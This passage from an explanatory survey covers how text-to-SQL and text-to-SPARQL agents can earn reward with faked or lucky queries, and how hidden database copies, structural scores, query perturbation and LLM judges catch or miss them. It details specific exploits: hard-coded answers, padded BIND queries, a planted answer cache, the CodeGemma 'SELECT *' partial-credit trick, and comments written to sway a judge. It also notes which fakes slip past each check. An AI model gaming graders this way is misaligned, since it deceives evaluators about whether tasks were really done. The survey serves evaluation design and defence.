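Both studies also made faking less likely than it is for an agent such as ARUQULA. Their models wrote each query from a single prompt and never saw a result, so they couldn't copy an answer from the graph or revise a query until the expected name appeared. When the prompt supplied identifiers, they came from the gold query. For the question about Saxony's biggest city, they would include Saxony, population and mayor, but not Leipzig or Burkhard Jung, so a model would probably find the honest query easier to write than the fake.

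## Controlled tests in SQL: planted fakes, hidden database copies and training

A query in SQL, the language of table databases, can return a hard-coded answer, as in `SELECT 12`. Comparing results on one database therefore has the same weakness as in SPARQL.

The experiments are better, though, because researchers have planted fakes and counted how many get credit. Rai and colleagues did this in November 2026 and also tested whether training with a reward that gives fakes no credit produces a better agent. They found no sign that it does.

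### Ten customers and ten orders

Rai and colleagues generated small retail databases with eight tables each, and wrote questions from 18 templates. One question asks how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025. Here, in simplified form, are the correct query and the one their agent wrote:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM grocery_orders WHERE year = 2025
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT order_id)    FROM grocery_orders WHERE year = 2025
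```

In the database the agent had explored, ten customers had placed one order each. The agent's query and the correct one both returned 10, so the agent got full credit. In a changed copy of the database, ten customers had placed one order each and two more had placed five between them. The correct answer was now 12, but the agent's query returned 15.

This query has a bug, but its number comes from the data, so it isn't a fake. The study covers both bugs and fakes, which need different defences.

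### The threat model and the two rewards

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and which attacks a defence should stop. In Rai and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is the agent itself. It sees the question, the table structure and the original database, but not the copies or the grading program. The defence should stop queries that are right by luck, "literal smuggling" (hard-coding an answer seen while exploring), hard-coded row identifiers, and tricks that exploit how the grader compares rows. Rai and colleagues leave out tampering with the grader and mistakes in the gold queries. Leaving out those mistakes matters for a benchmark such as DB25, which has many faulty gold queries.

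The study compares the usual reward with the strict one described earlier and with a milder version that averages over the hidden copies. As before, each C is 1 for a match with the gold query and 0 otherwise, with C₀ for the original database and C₁ to C_K for the copies:

```
single database:  C_0
strict:           C_0 × C_1 × ... × C_K
mean:             C_0 × (C_1 + ... + C_K) / K
```

Most questions had two copies of the database. If the query that counts orders passes on the original and one copy but fails on the other copy, the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5.

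Each copy contains one kind of edit, made in the part of the database needed to answer the question. Some edits change the correct answer, such as adding new customers or deleting 30% of the existing ones. Others preserve it, such as adding an order from an existing customer, which changes the number of orders but not the number of customers. Splitting a payment into two instalments leaves the total unchanged, but it can make a badly written query count the same order twice. Other edits add cancelled orders, refunds or out-of-date membership records.

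### What the copies caught

Before training an agent, the researchers graded a fixed set of queries for 1,302 questions. The set contained 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 with realistic bugs and 2,839 deliberate hacks. For the main result, they chose one copy of each kind at random and used the strict reward. The table gives the percentage of queries that got full credit.

| How the grader compares rows | Databases | Buggy queries | Hacks |
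|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores duplicates | original only | 37.5 | 54.1 |
| Counts duplicates | original only | 29.5 | 54.1 |
| Ignores duplicates | original and copies | 27.2 | 1.9 |
| Counts duplicates | original and copies | 16.8 | 1.9 |

None of the four versions rejected a correct query.

The 54.1% figure depends on the mix of hacks. For each question, the researchers wrote one query that returned the gold answer as a constant and one that returned no rows. They added 235 queries that selected the right rows by hard-coded identifiers. Scoring on the single database gave full credit to all 1,302 constant queries and all 235 identifier queries, which together make up 54.1% of the hacks. The empty queries all failed because the researchers had removed questions whose correct answer was empty.

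Testing on the hidden database copies caught every hard-coded answer. This follows from the constant-query argument, since a constant can match only where the correct answer stays the same, and every question had a copy where the correct answer changed.

All 54 hacks that survived had hard-coded identifiers, and they make up 23% of the hacks of that type. In each case, the answer-changing copy kept the same identifiers. Suppose the question asks how much each customer in Hamburg spent, and the query filters for customers 17, 42 and 63. If a copy adds a fourth customer in Hamburg, the query misses that customer and fails. But if a copy changes only what the three customers spent, the query returns the new amounts and passes.

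The perfect record on correct queries is partly due to the design, because Rai and colleagues kept a question only if every correct version of its query agreed with the gold query on every database. The result shows that sensible edits don't have to break correct queries, but a benchmark with ambiguous questions would probably produce some false alarms.

The copies did less well against bugs, reducing the share of buggy queries with full credit by 43%, short of the 50% target the researchers had set in advance. Some random copies didn't change the relevant rows. When the researchers chose copies they knew would expose the planted bugs, only 1.5% of the buggy queries got full credit, but an evaluator wouldn't normally know which copies would do this. A more realistic test used copies from a second program that made general changes without targeting particular bugs. With these, 17.2% of buggy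 queries and 2.3% of hacks got full credit, so the defence doesn't depend on guessing the agent's mistakes beforehand.

### Larger databases and stricter comparisons

A simpler defence would be to grade on one larger database, since fewer buggy queries pass by coincidence as the data grows. With 50 customers, 29.2% of the buggy queries passed, and with 500 only 0.8% did. Rai and colleagues also tried a single database of 150 customers, as much data as the original and two copies together. It let through 7.8% of the buggy queries, fewer than half as many as the hidden copies did, so it was the better test for honest mistakes.

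It caught none of the hacks. All the typed-in answers and hard-coded identifiers still got full credit, because the agent can copy them from the grader's database, whatever its size.

Another approach is to compare the results more carefully. Graders often treat a result as a set of rows, which ignores duplicates and order. *DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison that counts duplicates, checks the order if the gold query sorts its rows, and accepts the columns in any order. In the table above, the loose comparison gave full credit to all 203 queries that left out a necessary DISTINCT, while the strict one gave it to 28.6% of them. Neither caught more hacks than the other, because a typed-in copy of the right rows matches under any comparison.

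### Always answering "yes"

*AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a public Python library for building and training agents that use tools, including a reward for SQL tasks. Rai and colleagues also found an exploit in this reward. They tested it on 360 yes/no questions, of which 314 had the answer "yes".

Honest SQL scored 3.10 on every question. A query padded with `WHERE 1 = 1`, a condition that is always true, also scored 3.10 if the agent answered "yes" and the correct answer was "yes". On the 46 questions where the correct answer was "no", it scored −2.0, which brought its average down to 2.45. If half the correct answers had been "no", the average would have been 0.55, so the exploit worked partly because most of them were "yes".

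The library's maintainers accepted a fix that lowered the exploit's score to 2.20. An optional term that compares results helps in this case. With it, the exploit scored 1.20 and honest SQL scored 5.10.

### Training with hidden copies

The researchers then trained Tiny Aya Global, a small model with 3.35 billion parameters, to imitate 353 scripted examples. From that starting point, they trained it further with either the single-database reward or the mean reward on hidden copies, keeping everything else the same. They repeated the comparison with three seeds, numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the questions.

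They tested each model on 331 questions from new templates, with eight attempts per question. An answer counted as verified if the query was correct on the original database and on four copies not used in training. They also used Spider, a well-known text-to-SQL benchmark with many databases. All figures are percentages or differences in percentage points.

| Seed | Verified, single database | Verified, hidden copies | Difference | Difference on Spider |
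|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 9.0 | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.8 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 7.6 | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7 | 8.4 | −3.2 | +1.6 |

The model had scored 9.4% after imitation alone, so training with hidden copies didn't improve it. Training with the single database raised the score with two seeds and lowered it with one. Accounting for variation between seeds, the 95% interval for the difference between the rewards runs from −13.7 to +7.3 points, so either reward could be much better. Seed 1 alone gave the opposite result on both tests.

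The gain on Spider is just as uncertain, with an interval from −3.2 to +6.4 points. The models trained with hidden copies scored 29.3%, barely above the 29.1% after imitation alone, and those trained on the single database fell to 27.8%. The verified scores also somewhat overstate accuracy, because the four test copies caught only 54 of the 103 buggy queries that passed on the original test databases.

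### Why the two rewards taught nearly the same thing

The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times, in this case six. It then makes attempts that score above the average of the six more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all six score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

Most of the training questions had become easy for the model. Between 84% and 88% of attempts passed on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those would have failed on a copy. The two rewards therefore disagreed on about 5% to 7% of attempts. In one run with hidden copies, only 28 of the 240 groups contained unequal scores, and the single-database reward would have given unequal scores in 26 of those 28, so the model had little to learn from under either reward. Training also didn't include out-of-date records, which came up in about two thirds of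 the test questions.

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, give a formal version of this explanation. For a reward R and a type of error e, they define sensitivity as

```
| average R when e is present − average R when e is absent |
```

If the sensitivity is zero, training does not systematically make the error rarer or more common. In the paper's simulations, 20% of queries had a faulty join at the start of training (a join combines rows from different tables). When the faulty joins never changed the result, the rate was still 20% after 2,000 training steps. When 30% of them did change it, the rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps, compared with 2.1% under a reward that checked the joins directly. The simulated model had only two error rates to learn, so these results illustrate the argument but can't be used to predict what a language model would do.

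Typed-in answers are different because the reward can favour them. On a single database, a correct typed-in answer earns a reward of 1, just as a correct honest query does. If the agent's typed-in answers are right more often than its honest queries, training will tend to produce more of them. Nair and colleagues' formula takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the reward encourages or discourages typed-in answers.

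Rai and colleagues also tried a harder set of 36 questions, chosen because 89% of the model's passes on them were lucky, and the two rewards often disagreed on this set. During training with the single-database reward, the share of attempts that passed on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 58.8% to 72.9%. With the strict hidden-copy reward, it stayed at about 53%. The single-database reward seems to have reinforced lucky mistakes, but the final verified scores were close, at 7.1% for the single database and 6.3% for hidden copies. The comparison used only one seed, so it isn't enough to determine whether frequent disagreement leads to better agents.

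Realistic questions may produce more disagreement. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a program called VeriEQL to check queries that had earned a positive reward while training Kimi-K2.6. VeriEQL looks for a small database on which two queries return different results. It found one for 32.8% of the rewarded queries on average, and the share didn't fall as the model improved. In one case, the model averaged item prices instead of order totals but still earned the reward because the customer's orders happened to contain one item each.

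Zhu and colleagues lowered the reward for such queries from 1 to 0.8 and penalized the model for skipping the steps that make it use the background information supplied with a question. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of BIRD, another popular benchmark. This is more encouraging than Rai and colleagues' result, but Zhu and colleagues tested both changes together, so the gain may have come mostly from the penalties.

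### A planted cache of answers

The results above don't show whether training can teach an agent to type in answers, so Rai and colleagues tested this in a small pilot. They added a table of saved reports to every database, listing the correct answers to half of that database's questions. The hidden copies contained the same table, but its answers were out of date. A query that read the table could therefore pass on the original database but would fail on any copy where the correct answer was different.

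After ordinary imitation training, the model never read the table in 360 attempts. The researchers had to put the trick into 35 of the 353 scripted examples, after which the model used it in 16.9% of test attempts. Further training reduced this to 2.1% with the single-database reward and 1.5% with the strict reward on hidden copies.

The single-database reward didn't reinforce the trick because reading the table earned less during training, an average of 0.65 compared with 0.88 for other attempts. Only half of the answers were in the table, and the model could solve most of the questions honestly. Rai and colleagues conclude that a useful test would need a hack that earns more reward than trying to solve the task, for example on questions the model can't answer. An agent querying a messy graph may be in that position if it already knows the answer but can't find the predicate that leads to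 it.

The researchers also read 48 wrong test attempts by hand, including 18 that had passed on the original database, and found no hacks or hard-coded answers. A hard-coded answer that worked would have been among those 18, and finding none can't rule out a rate as high as about 15% among such passes. The agent's instructions also included "do not hard-code values", and the retail data was synthetic, so the model couldn't have memorized any answers. The study shows that a single-database reward gives full credit to fakes, but it is weak evidence about how often agents write them.

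### Partial credit and the CodeGemma run

An earlier experiment did produce reward hacking without anyone planting it. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, trained two models with seven billion parameters, CodeGemma and SQLCoder, on questions about athletes' medals. They worried that a reward for exact answers alone would be too rare to learn from, so they added partial credit:

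| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The query fails to run | −100 |
| The query runs | 1 |
| Its result overlaps with the correct answer | 0 to 100 more |
| Its result is exactly right | 1,000 more |

One question asked for the city where the athlete Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals. CodeGemma wrote a query that began with `SELECT *`, which returns every column, and filtered only by the athlete's name. The result listed all the athlete's medals with their cities and tournaments. The query earned 101 points because the right city, Kuala Lumpur, was included in that list. The model could reuse the query for other athletes by changing the name, and training kept reinforcing it.

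The overlap score evidently didn't penalise extra values. F1 would have been harder to exploit. If the correct city were one of ten values returned, precision would be 0.1, recall 1 and F1 about 0.18.

The way GRPO uses scores may explain how training could encourage a `SELECT *` query worth 101 points when an exact answer earned 1,101. Kulkarni and Srikumar generated two queries per question, subtracted the average of the two scores from each and divided by their standard deviation. With only two scores, the better query always gets the same positive value and the worse one the matching negative value, however large the gap. The 1,000-point bonus could therefore decide which query was better, but it couldn't increase the value that query received. The `SELECT *` query came out ahead whenever the other query wasn't exactly right.

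If the other query is exactly right less than half the time, returning everything therefore earns more reward on average. Before this training, CodeGemma got 49.5% of the main test questions exactly right, and 32.3% of a separate set of hard ones. SQLCoder started lower, at 31.5% on the main test, but never learned to return everything. A model has to write such a query at least occasionally before training can reinforce it, just as Rai and colleagues' model had to see the saved reports in use.

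CodeGemma's accuracy hardly changed, from 49.5% to 49.7%, while the share of queries that failed to run fell from 11.1% to 4.5%. SQLCoder improved to 49.8%.

The `SELECT *` query takes its rows from the database, so its answer isn't typed in. One query from the trained SQLCoder comes closer to that kind of fake. Asked how many medals Valéria Kumizaki won in her twenties, the model hard-coded the years 2010 to 2020 instead of calculating them from her year of birth. The query returned 9 when the answer was 5. If the guessed years had been right, the query would have got full credit on that database despite the hard-coded step.

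Kulkarni and Srikumar also tested the models on tables with altered details, such as the years and types of medals. The trained SQLCoder scored 47.1% on these tables, close to its 49.8% on the originals. A memorized medal count would usually be wrong for the altered data, so probably few of the model's correct queries contained one. The comparison is rough because the two test sets contain different numbers of questions.

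Partial credit is still in use. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 0.2 points to any query that runs but returns the wrong result. Returning more rows doesn't raise the score, so the CodeGemma trick wouldn't help, but `SELECT 1` would earn the 0.2 points.

### The test suites of 2020

Grading on several databases is an older idea. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) introduced it for Spider in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, mainly to catch queries that returned the right result by coincidence. They first made small changes to each gold query, producing an average of 94 variants, or "neighbours", per query. If the gold query selects people aged 34 or over, one neighbour selects people over 34 and another selects people aged 33 or over.

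Zhong and colleagues then generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables and kept only those that exposed a neighbour the earlier ones had missed. To tell "34 or over" from "over 34", for example, at least one database must contain someone aged exactly 34. This left an average of 42 databases per question, but many questions shared databases, so there were 695 in all. They took up 3.27 gigabytes, compared with about 0.1 for the original databases, and running the gold queries on them took 75 minutes instead of 1.2.

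The researchers graded queries from 21 systems. On average, wrong queries passed on the original databases for 6.5% of all questions and 11.0% of those in the hardest group. Rai and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 when they graded published answers from eight Spider systems. Between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries that passed on the original data failed on at least one database in the suite, though some of those failures came from ties or ambiguous questions.

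Zhong and colleagues saw no attempts to game their suites but warned that this could change once researchers began to optimise for the new score. The suites are public, so a developer could train on them. Rai and colleagues mainly differed by hiding the copies from the agent and using them in the reward.

Later work has made the extra databases easier to produce and better at exposing errors. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses language models to generate a database from the question and the table structure, without the gold query. Requiring queries to match the gold query's results on both the original and the generated database lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 points. On the harder benchmark Spider 2.0, GPT 5.4 scored 40.0% with the original databases, and its score fell by 10.4 or 14.1 points depending on which model generated the data. However, the gold query returned nothing on about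 a fifth of the generated databases for that benchmark, so a query that always returned nothing would have passed on those databases.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searched directly for a database on which each system's query and the gold query would return different results. Measured accuracy on BIRD fell by 11.3% to 14.2%, but the gold query was often wrong. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and a misplaced OR in the gold query's filter made it ignore one of the two normal values. Queries from all ten systems disagreed with the gold query on some database. The one printed in the paper was correct and had returned the same date of birth as the gold query on the original data, but a test on hidden database copies would have marked it wrong.

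### Hidden copies of a public knowledge graph

Zhong and colleagues thought their method could work for knowledge graphs if each gold query had neighbouring queries with slightly different meanings and the generator had information about which type of value belongs where. The neighbouring queries are easy to write. For the question about Saxony's biggest city, one could sort the cities in the opposite order or drop the restriction to Saxony. The type information is harder to get, because DBpedia doesn't enforce types as strictly as a SQL database can.

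Editing the real graph would be more practical than generating a new one. The TEXT2SPARQL organisers already run every submitted query themselves, so they could run it again on a changed graph without any work from the teams. With 100 questions and two copies per question, this means 200 extra runs per system. To avoid making a full copy of DBpedia for every question, the organisers could combine edits that don't affect one another, or make an edit, run both queries and undo it.

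The edits have to be consistent. DBpedia may record a mayor under both `dbo:mayor` and `dbp:mayor`. If an evaluator changes only one of them, a genuine query that uses the other will return the old mayor and fail. If the question asks for the mayor's birthplace, the data must also include one for the new mayor.

Hard-coded identifiers need particular care because they were the only hacks to survive in Rai and colleagues' main test. In SQL, an evaluator can often renumber the rows. In a graph, an honest query needs the correct IRIs for its predicates and classes and for anything the question names, such as Saxony. The evaluator could keep those IRIs and give every other entity a new IRI and label in the copy. Ning and colleagues hid entities in a similar way before their agents started work, but in this test the agent would explore the normal graph and only its final query would run on the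 renamed copy.

The honest Saxony query and the gold query would then both return the mayor's new IRI. The query with Leipzig typed in would return nothing, and the one with the mayor typed in would return an IRI that no longer exists in the graph. A filter on the name "Burkhard" would also fail. Renaming would not catch hard-coded numbers, so the evaluator would need a second copy with different facts. The renaming would also need exceptions for entities that honest queries have to use, such as the class "city" in Wikidata, which has its own Q number.

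SPARQL also has a loophole that the retail databases didn't, because its SERVICE keyword lets a query fetch data from another server. If the evaluator's server allows this, a query run on the hidden copy could look up the original facts on the public DBpedia site, so the evaluator should block SERVICE requests.

Before using such copies for scoring, an evaluator should test them on several correct queries per question, written by different people or systems. If many of these queries are rejected, the likely cause is inconsistent edits, ambiguous questions or faulty gold queries. The evaluator should also make new edits for each round of a competition, because developers can train on the copies once they are public.

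## Scores that examine the query as well as its results

Hidden copies require a graph that the evaluator can edit consistently, but an evaluator with only the original graph can still examine the submitted query. Researchers have compared the query's structure or identifiers with those of the gold query, altered the query to see whether its answer changed, and asked language models to judge the query.

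Their tests used ordinary mistakes and did not measure how many planted hard-coded SPARQL answers would get through, so what follows about the mayor queries is inferred from each method's rules.

### Comparing structure

The strictest score requires a query to have the same text as the gold query. *T2S-Metrics* (Taghzouti, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the queries that the 2025 TEXT2SPARQL systems wrote for the corporate questions, and none matched. The paper's software library has more than 20 scores, including BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. BLEU gives partial credit, but it takes off marks for harmless differences, such as using VALUES where the gold query uses FILTER. Smeros and colleagues used the library to plot the results of the 2026 challenge, so at least one participant already has the software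 for such scores.

Comparing triple patterns avoids some of these problems. *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization* (Dai, Xiu and Niyato, 2025) calculates an F1 over the patterns in the two queries' WHERE clauses, ignoring filters and variable names. The BIND query with the mayor's name has no triple patterns, so it would score zero.

Soru and Oyewale scored four parts of each query separately: the entities, the predicates, the inner operators such as COUNT, and the outer operators that set the query's overall form. In their study, one language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts, rules and code of a text-to-SPARQL agent and tested each version on the DBpedia questions from the 2025 challenge. The agent ran on the model DeepSeek v3.2. These are four of its nine versions:

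| Version | Entities | Predicates | Inner operators | Outer operators | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

No version did better than 0.22 overall, though the first version reached 0.23 when it ran on Qwen 3.5 122B. Predicates were the main weakness and never rose above 0.31. (Soru and Oyewale call the overall figure exact match in one place and F1 in another, so it is hard to compare with other teams' scores.)

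Such a breakdown could help to find fakes, because a query with the right result and none of the right predicates is worth checking. But it also measures how well an agent imitates the annotators' habits. Versions 2 and 4 were the only ones without a rule to prefer `dbo:` predicates over `dbp:` ones, and they had the lowest overall scores. Another rule was to leave the column that holds a count unnamed, though a name doesn't change the number returned. The score for outer operators rose from 0.77 to 0.86 in the version that introduced this rule and three other changes.

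### Two counts of science-fiction authors

Soru and Oyewale suspect that the benchmark caused many of the remaining errors, because DBpedia often has several predicates for the same relation. Their example is the question about how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. Here are the gold query and the one their agent wrote with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the syntax tidied:

```
# Gold query: 2,892
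SELECT DISTINCT (COUNT(?author) AS ?count)
WHERE {
  ?work dbo:literaryGenre dbr:Science_fiction .
  ?work dbo:author ?author .
}

# Agent's query: 1,116
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?author) AS ?count)
WHERE {
  ?work dbp:genre dbr:Science_fiction .
  ?work dbo:author ?author .
}
```

Soru and Oyewale consider both queries arguably correct. Both genre predicates are reasonable, and they cover overlapping but different sets of works. The gold query also counts authors more than once, which the agent's query avoids. Neither query checks that the works are novels. When the agent added that condition, the count fell to zero, because DBpedia classes few works as novels.

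Result-set scoring gives the agent 0 for answering 1,116. Comparing triple patterns gives it 0.5, because one of its query's two patterns matches the gold query. The best argument for structural scores is that they can give partial credit to a query whose result, a single count, can only be right or wrong.

Soru and Oyewale recommend combining the two kinds of score, though they don't propose a formula, and a simple average would still favour fakes. The constant query `SELECT (2892 AS ?count) WHERE {}` gets 1 for its result and 0 for its structure, an average of 0.5. The agent's query gets 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.25. More generally, suppose that results have weight w, structure has weight 1 − w, and an honest query with the wrong result has a structural score of t. The constant query comes out ahead whenever

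```
w > (1 − w) × t
```

With t = 0.5, this happens when results count for more than a third of the total. Multiplying the two scores would give the constant query zero, but it would also give the agent's query zero. The structural score is probably more useful as a filter to find queries that get full marks for results and almost none for structure, so that a person can read them.

Combining scores also doesn't help the honest agent much. Soru and Oyewale point out that feedback from the database can give an agent good reasons to depart from the gold query, but a structural score penalises it for doing so. Some of ARUQULA's good queries already lost marks for returning different rows, and they could lose more for using different predicates.

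### Counting shared identifiers

A looser comparison ignores how the parts of a query fit together and only checks which IRIs the query shares with the gold query. An earlier version of LLM-KG-Bench, a testing framework whose developers include several members of the ARUQULA team, had two scores of this kind. In *Assessing SPARQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Meyer, Frey and colleagues (2024) calculated precision, recall and F1 for the full IRIs, and again for the last part of each IRI alone. The second score treats `dbo:mayor` and `dbp:mayor` as the same, so confusing the two, one of the most common errors on DBpedia, would not lower the score.

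The table applies the scores to the question about the mayor of Saxony's biggest city. The gold query is the one that ranks the cities by population, and the graph is assumed to list mayors under both predicates. All figures are F1 values.

| Query | Results | Triple patterns | Full IRIs | Last part of IRIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same as the gold query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, but with `dbo:mayor` | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
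| Leipzig typed in | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mayor typed in with BIND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, plus the gold query's patterns as padding | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Population above 600,000 instead of a ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The structural scores separate the two simple fakes from both honest queries, but they miss the last two fakes. The padded query contains all the right patterns, but they aren't connected to the typed-in name. An agent that hard-codes an answer because it can't find the right predicates couldn't write that padding, though one trained on the score might learn to. The last query gets full marks on every score because the triple-pattern comparison ignores filters and the number 600,000 isn't an IRI.

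LLM-KG-Bench didn't use identifier overlap in its main score even in 2024. That score was

```
combined = 0.2 × (1 if the query parses, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × F1 of the results
```

so a correct BIND query would have scored 1. Meyer, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks*, describe version 3 of the framework, which keeps the formula. They list the scores that matter most for text-to-SPARQL, and identifier overlap isn't among them.

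The framework could still produce useful evidence about faked queries. In some of its tasks, the prompt contains an entire graph of only 29 triples, so the model can read the answer before it writes the query. The 2024 version also told the model when its query returned nothing and allowed up to three attempts. For version 3, Meyer and colleagues ran 41 models on 26 tasks, nine of them text-to-SPARQL, and published logs of about 45,000 dialogues. The framework can apply new scoring code to stored answers, so a researcher could count the constant queries from dozens of models without running any of them again.

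### Changing the query instead of the graph

Dai, Xiu and Niyato built a different kind of check into SchemaForge, their text-to-SPARQL system. Instead of changing the data, as hidden copies do, SchemaForge changes the query. It doesn't need a gold query, so it can run the check before giving the user an answer. Each variant contains one of these changes:

- another predicate that links the same types of things;
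- another entity of the same type;
- a filter removed;
- a filter made stricter;
- a triple pattern removed.

Let B be the original answers and B₁ to B_m the answers of the m variants. The system calculates their average overlap:

```
R = (1/m) × Σ |B ∩ B_i| / |B ∪ B_i|
```

If R is above 0.8, SchemaForge revises or rejects the query, on the assumption that the query's conditions barely affect its results. One question, for example, asks which stadiums have hosted no concerts. SchemaForge's query returned three stadiums, and removing its NOT EXISTS condition returned all nine. The overlap R was 3/9, or 0.33, so the condition mattered and the query passed. Without SchemaForge, the underlying model had left out the condition and returned all nine stadiums.

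Dai and colleagues tested the system on 994 Spider4SPARQL questions about 20 graphs. With three variants per query, it answered 64.18% correctly, compared with 60.53% without the check. The standard deviation over three runs was about 1.2 points for each figure, so the gain is probably real. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 raised the share of queries that the system rejected or repaired from 24% to 37%, but accuracy fell to 61.72%, evidently because the stricter setting rejected good queries too. All these accuracies are based on comparing results on the original data, so they don't show whether the check stops fakes.

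It would probably accept the BIND query. Replacing Burkhard Jung with another mayor, Dirk Hilbert, changes the answer completely, so R is 0 and the query looks as sensitive as possible. The query with Leipzig typed in also passes, because swapping in Dresden gives a different mayor. If the system only swaps entities inside triple patterns, the BIND query has no variants at all, and the paper doesn't define R for that case.

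The check works better on padded fakes. If the BIND query includes an unconnected pattern about cities in Saxony, variants that change Saxony to Bavaria or drop the pattern still return Burkhard Jung. If all the variants are of this sort, R is 1 and the query fails. But if one of three variants replaces the mayor's name, R drops to 0.67 and the query passes.

Another SchemaForge rule would be more useful here. The system accepts a query with an empty result only if the WHERE clause contains every predicate and type that the question requires, according to the system's own analysis. Applying this rule to all queries would catch both simple fakes, since neither includes the state or the population. This would be a version of evidence coverage that checks the query instead of the search log. The padded fake would pass, but the variants might catch it.

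### Judges that see the gold query

A language model can read a query as a person would and notice that it contains a fixed name where it should compute a ranking. In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a language model's judgments of SQL queries agree with people's. Three people, each with over three years of database experience, reviewed 200 queries that two systems had written for the BIRD benchmark. Half of the queries had returned the same result as the gold query, and half had not.

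The reviewers rejected 21 of the 100 queries with matching results and accepted 17 of the 100 without them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 62.00 out of 100 between the reviewers and result matching. It was 87.04 between the reviewers and FLEX, which used GPT-4o to judge the queries.

The judge sees the question, the table structure, both queries and any background information. If the results differ, FLEX tells it to look for a legitimate reason, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong gold query. If they match, it must look for mistakes that may not show up in the current data, such as missing conditions. FLEX doesn't show the judge the results in this case, because seeing matching results made it too lenient and reduced its agreement with the reviewers on these queries from 88% to 82%.

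A successful fake always has matching results, and FLEX judged such queries less reliably. It agreed with the reviewers on 88 of the 100 queries whose results matched, compared with 99 of the 100 whose results differed. Up to 12 of the disagreements in the matching group could be bad queries that FLEX missed, out of 21 bad queries in that group.

The judge correctly objected to a query that used the wrong column for how schools are funded but got the right count, 2, by coincidence. It failed to object to a query that grouped test scores by school name, which would merge two schools with the same name. In another case, the judge seems to have been right to accept a query that the reviewers rejected. They objected that the query counted all rows instead of only those with a charter number, but it had already restricted the rows to a particular charter number, so the two counts are always equal.

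The judge depends heavily on the gold query. Without it, kappa fell to 29.36, and agreement with the reviewers on queries with matching results fell to 72%, below the 79% that accepting all of those queries would have achieved.

A judge like this would very probably detect the BIND query, since the gold query ranks cities and the BIND query doesn't read the data. The query with Leipzig typed in is harder to detect, because a model that can recall that Leipzig is Saxony's biggest city may mark the shortcut correct. The judge therefore needs to check whether the query would still work if the data changed, which FLEX's instructions encourage.

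The wording of the judge's instructions matters for SPARQL too. The judge in Taghzouti and colleagues' library gives a single score for correctness, efficiency, readability and good practice. A BIND query is fast and easy to read, so it could earn marks unrelated to the question. An agent could also use comments in the query to persuade the judge, so the evaluator should remove them before the judge reads it.

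### Judges that work without a gold query

A company that uses text-to-SQL on its own data usually has no gold query for a new question. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) compares three checks for this situation, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a direct critique, the model reads the question and the query and decides whether they match. In a round trip, the model turns the query back into a question without seeing the original, and a separate call compares the two questions. In the third check, the model invents a small database, works out the right answer to the question from that data, and compares it with what the query returns.

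| Check | Wrong queries accepted (%) | Correct queries rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5 | 6.2 |
| Round trip | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| Invented database | 59.5 | 16.9 |
| All three must accept | 36.4 | 32.6 |

Together, the three checks caught about 64% of the wrong queries but also rejected a third of the correct ones. Using them to decide when a system should decline to answer raised the accuracy of its answers from 73.0% to 83.1%, but the system then answered only 59.2% of the questions.

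"Correct" here means that a query returned the same result as the gold query, or was the gold query itself. A hard-coded answer would therefore count as correct, and a check that rejected it would score lower. Alrashed and colleagues point out that judging queries by matching results would require them to accept `SELECT 16`, which they call a "cheating" query.

They also read 90 of the gold queries that the invented-database check had rejected, and found that 63 were wrong or belonged to an ambiguous question. After correcting for such cases, they estimate that the check rejects about 4% of correct queries and accepts about 41% of wrong ones. It is therefore better than the table suggests, but still misses many errors.

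The round trip seems well suited to catching fakes. The model would have to translate the BIND query as something like "Return Burkhard Jung", which is clearly not the original question. The query with the population threshold would become "Who are the mayors of Saxon cities with more than 600,000 people?", and a filter on the name would become a question about people called Burkhard. These fakes pass the structural scores or the empty-graph test, but they look odd in plain language. But the query with Leipzig typed in would become "Who is the mayor of Leipzig?", and a model that knows the city's size might accept that as equivalent to the original question.

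An invented database serves the same purpose as a hidden copy and doesn't need a gold query, but a model asked to invent data about Saxony may well write down the real cities and their real mayors. The BIND query would then return the expected name and pass. Telling the model to use fictional people and change the order of the cities would solve this, as long as the database keeps the identifiers that the question refers to.

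### How the methods compare

The table below includes hidden copies and plain result comparison for reference. Its judgments about which fakes each method catches are based on how the method works, assuming the agent has not adapted its query to the check.

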